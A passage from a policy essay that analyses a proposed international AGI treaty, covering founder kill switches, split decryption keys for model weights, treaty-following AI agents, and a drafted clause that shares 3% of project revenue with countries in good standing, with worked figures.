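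Whoever controls a kill switch can use it without anyone's permission, so false alarms matter a great deal. If any of the nine founders could use it alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for political reasons, the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17%. If two founders had to act together, it would fall to about 1.3%, assuming their decisions are independent. Requiring two founders would barely reduce the protection against a real seizure, because if each had a 70% chance of responding, at least two almost certainly would. The founders would still have to notice the seizure in time, and the switch would have to work when soldiers controlled the building.

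Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to use it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. A government that copied the decrypted weights would no longer need anyone's part of the key, and turning off the original data centres would not delete the copy.

MacAskill also argues that the United States would give up so little by joining that the other countries' threats hardly need to be credible. This is a reasonable explanation of why it would sign, but it gives less assurance that the United States would keep to the agreement later, when even a small concession might seem unnecessary.

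*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a safeguard into AI systems. States would deploy agents that generally follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If the treaty required states to declare sites that hold chips, for example, an agent would refuse an official's order to move a thousand chips to an undeclared site. Nobody would need to catch the official afterwards or vote on a penalty. This proposal is the most direct answer to the problem of dominance, because a country that owes its power to its AI systems couldn't use them to violate the treaty.

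Other countries would have to be sure that the government was really using these systems, since it could retrain its agents or keep a second set without the restriction. To rule this out, inspectors would need to examine which models it runs, and for that they would again need access to its data centres. The article also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later.

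An agent would also have to interpret the treaty. One option in the article is for it to apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the standard rules for interpreting agreements between states. These rules require interpretation in good faith, so a machine would still have to judge that vague standard. States could instead write special rules and appoint arbitrators for doubtful cases. Either way, an agent could apply a ban on undeclared chips much more reliably than a promise of a "fair share". With a precise formula, it could even withhold other payments until the one due had been made.

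All these safeguards are strongest before anyone becomes dominant. A country that expects to lose its bargaining power should ask for some of its benefits early, because stopping future payments is easier than taking back money already paid.

### A backstop for the fair share

Countries in good standing would receive two financial promises under MacAskill's treaty. One is precise. They share 10% of the project's equity, half of it equally among countries and half according to population. Suppose the project distributes $500 billion in profits, and 150 countries with 5 billion people are in good standing. Their part is $50 billion. A country of 50 million people gets

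$25 billion / 150 + $25 billion × (50 million / 5 billion) = $167 million + $250 million,

or about $417 million in total. That is a little over $8 a person. A country of 1 million would get about $172 a person, because the equal half takes no account of size. The United States would receive $260 billion, or around $765 for each American, though it would have paid for its shares and the other countries would not.

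The other promise is a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", but the draft defines neither the share nor the resources. They might be minerals that become worth mining once machines do the work, or asteroids that nobody can reach today. The equity doesn't guarantee much either, because the project might distribute nothing. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the project could easily spend its profits on the next model. Members could also vote to transfer its intellectual property to a private company, which would then earn the profits.

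A backstop could count revenue, which is harder to make disappear:

> 1. The Members shall give countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources.
>
> 2. Without limiting paragraph 1, if the Members and two-thirds of those countries have not agreed on the shares by 31 December 2030, the Project shall pay into a Fund 3% of its Revenue for 2031 and for each later year until they agree. Each payment is due on 31 March of the following year.
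>
> 3. "Revenue" means everything that the Project, its contractors and its licensees receive for the use of Project models, or from a resource listed in Annex B, before deducting costs. The Auditor shall value a sale to a related company at the price an unrelated buyer would pay.
>
> 4. The Auditor shall certify the amount. If the Auditor does not have complete accounts by 1 March, the Project shall pay twice the previous year's amount or $100 billion, whichever is greater. If the Members and the Fund have not chosen an Auditor within 60 days of a vacancy, the President of the International Court of Justice shall appoint one.
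>
> 5. The Fund shall divide each payment among countries in good standing, half equally and half by population. If the Members find that a country has lost its good standing, the Fund shall keep that country's share until an arbitrator reviews the finding. If the arbitrator confirms it, the share goes to the other countries.
>
> 6. The Fund shall hold a part of the key without which nobody can decrypt a new Project model. It shall release that part when, and only when, the Auditor confirms that every payment due has arrived.
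>
> 7. The Members may amend this article only with the consent of two-thirds of countries in good standing.

If the project and its contractors took in $2 trillion in 2031, the Fund would receive $60 billion. The country of 50 million would get $200 million from the equal half and $300 million from the other half, even if the project reinvested all its profits. As with the Iran snapback, the default takes effect if the members fail to agree, so no one has to prove that they negotiated in bad faith. The date also avoids any argument about whether AGI has arrived.

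The 3% is the disagreement point for the talks on the fair share, meaning what the countries in good standing receive if the talks fail. If those countries doubted they could get more than 3%, they would reject every offer and collect it. Members would stall if they expected any fair deal to make them give up more than that. Most of the real bargaining would therefore be over the 3% itself, before anyone signed, when the other countries have the most to withhold.

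Members could still avoid some of the cost by letting their own governments and companies use the models free of charge, which would produce no revenue to count. A mine that a company found with a model's help would fall outside the formula if its mineral wasn't in Annex B, and members would have little reason to add that mineral. The general promise in paragraph 1 covers both cases, but applying it means arguing about what is fair. A wider definition of revenue would catch more of the benefits, but also a lot of mining that has nothing to do with AI.

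Members would save nothing by taking away a country's good standing, since its share would stay in the Fund or go to the other countries. They might instead argue about who counts as a country, because even the smallest would get $200 million from the half that is divided equally. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join, so Taiwan's status would be an obvious source of dispute if it stayed outside the project.

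The Fund's part of the key is the only term that doesn't depend on members being willing to obey a ruling. The Fund would have to pay for its own independence, perhaps from the first year's money, and members would worry about trustees holding up a useful model for political reasons. Paragraph 6 therefore ties the release to the auditor's certificate and gives the trustees no choice. The key would have no effect on models that members had already decrypted. Once a government had copied a model good enough to design its successors, it could stop paying and do without the key. This is a strong reason to make the first payment due in March 2032, whether or not anyone has built AGI by then.
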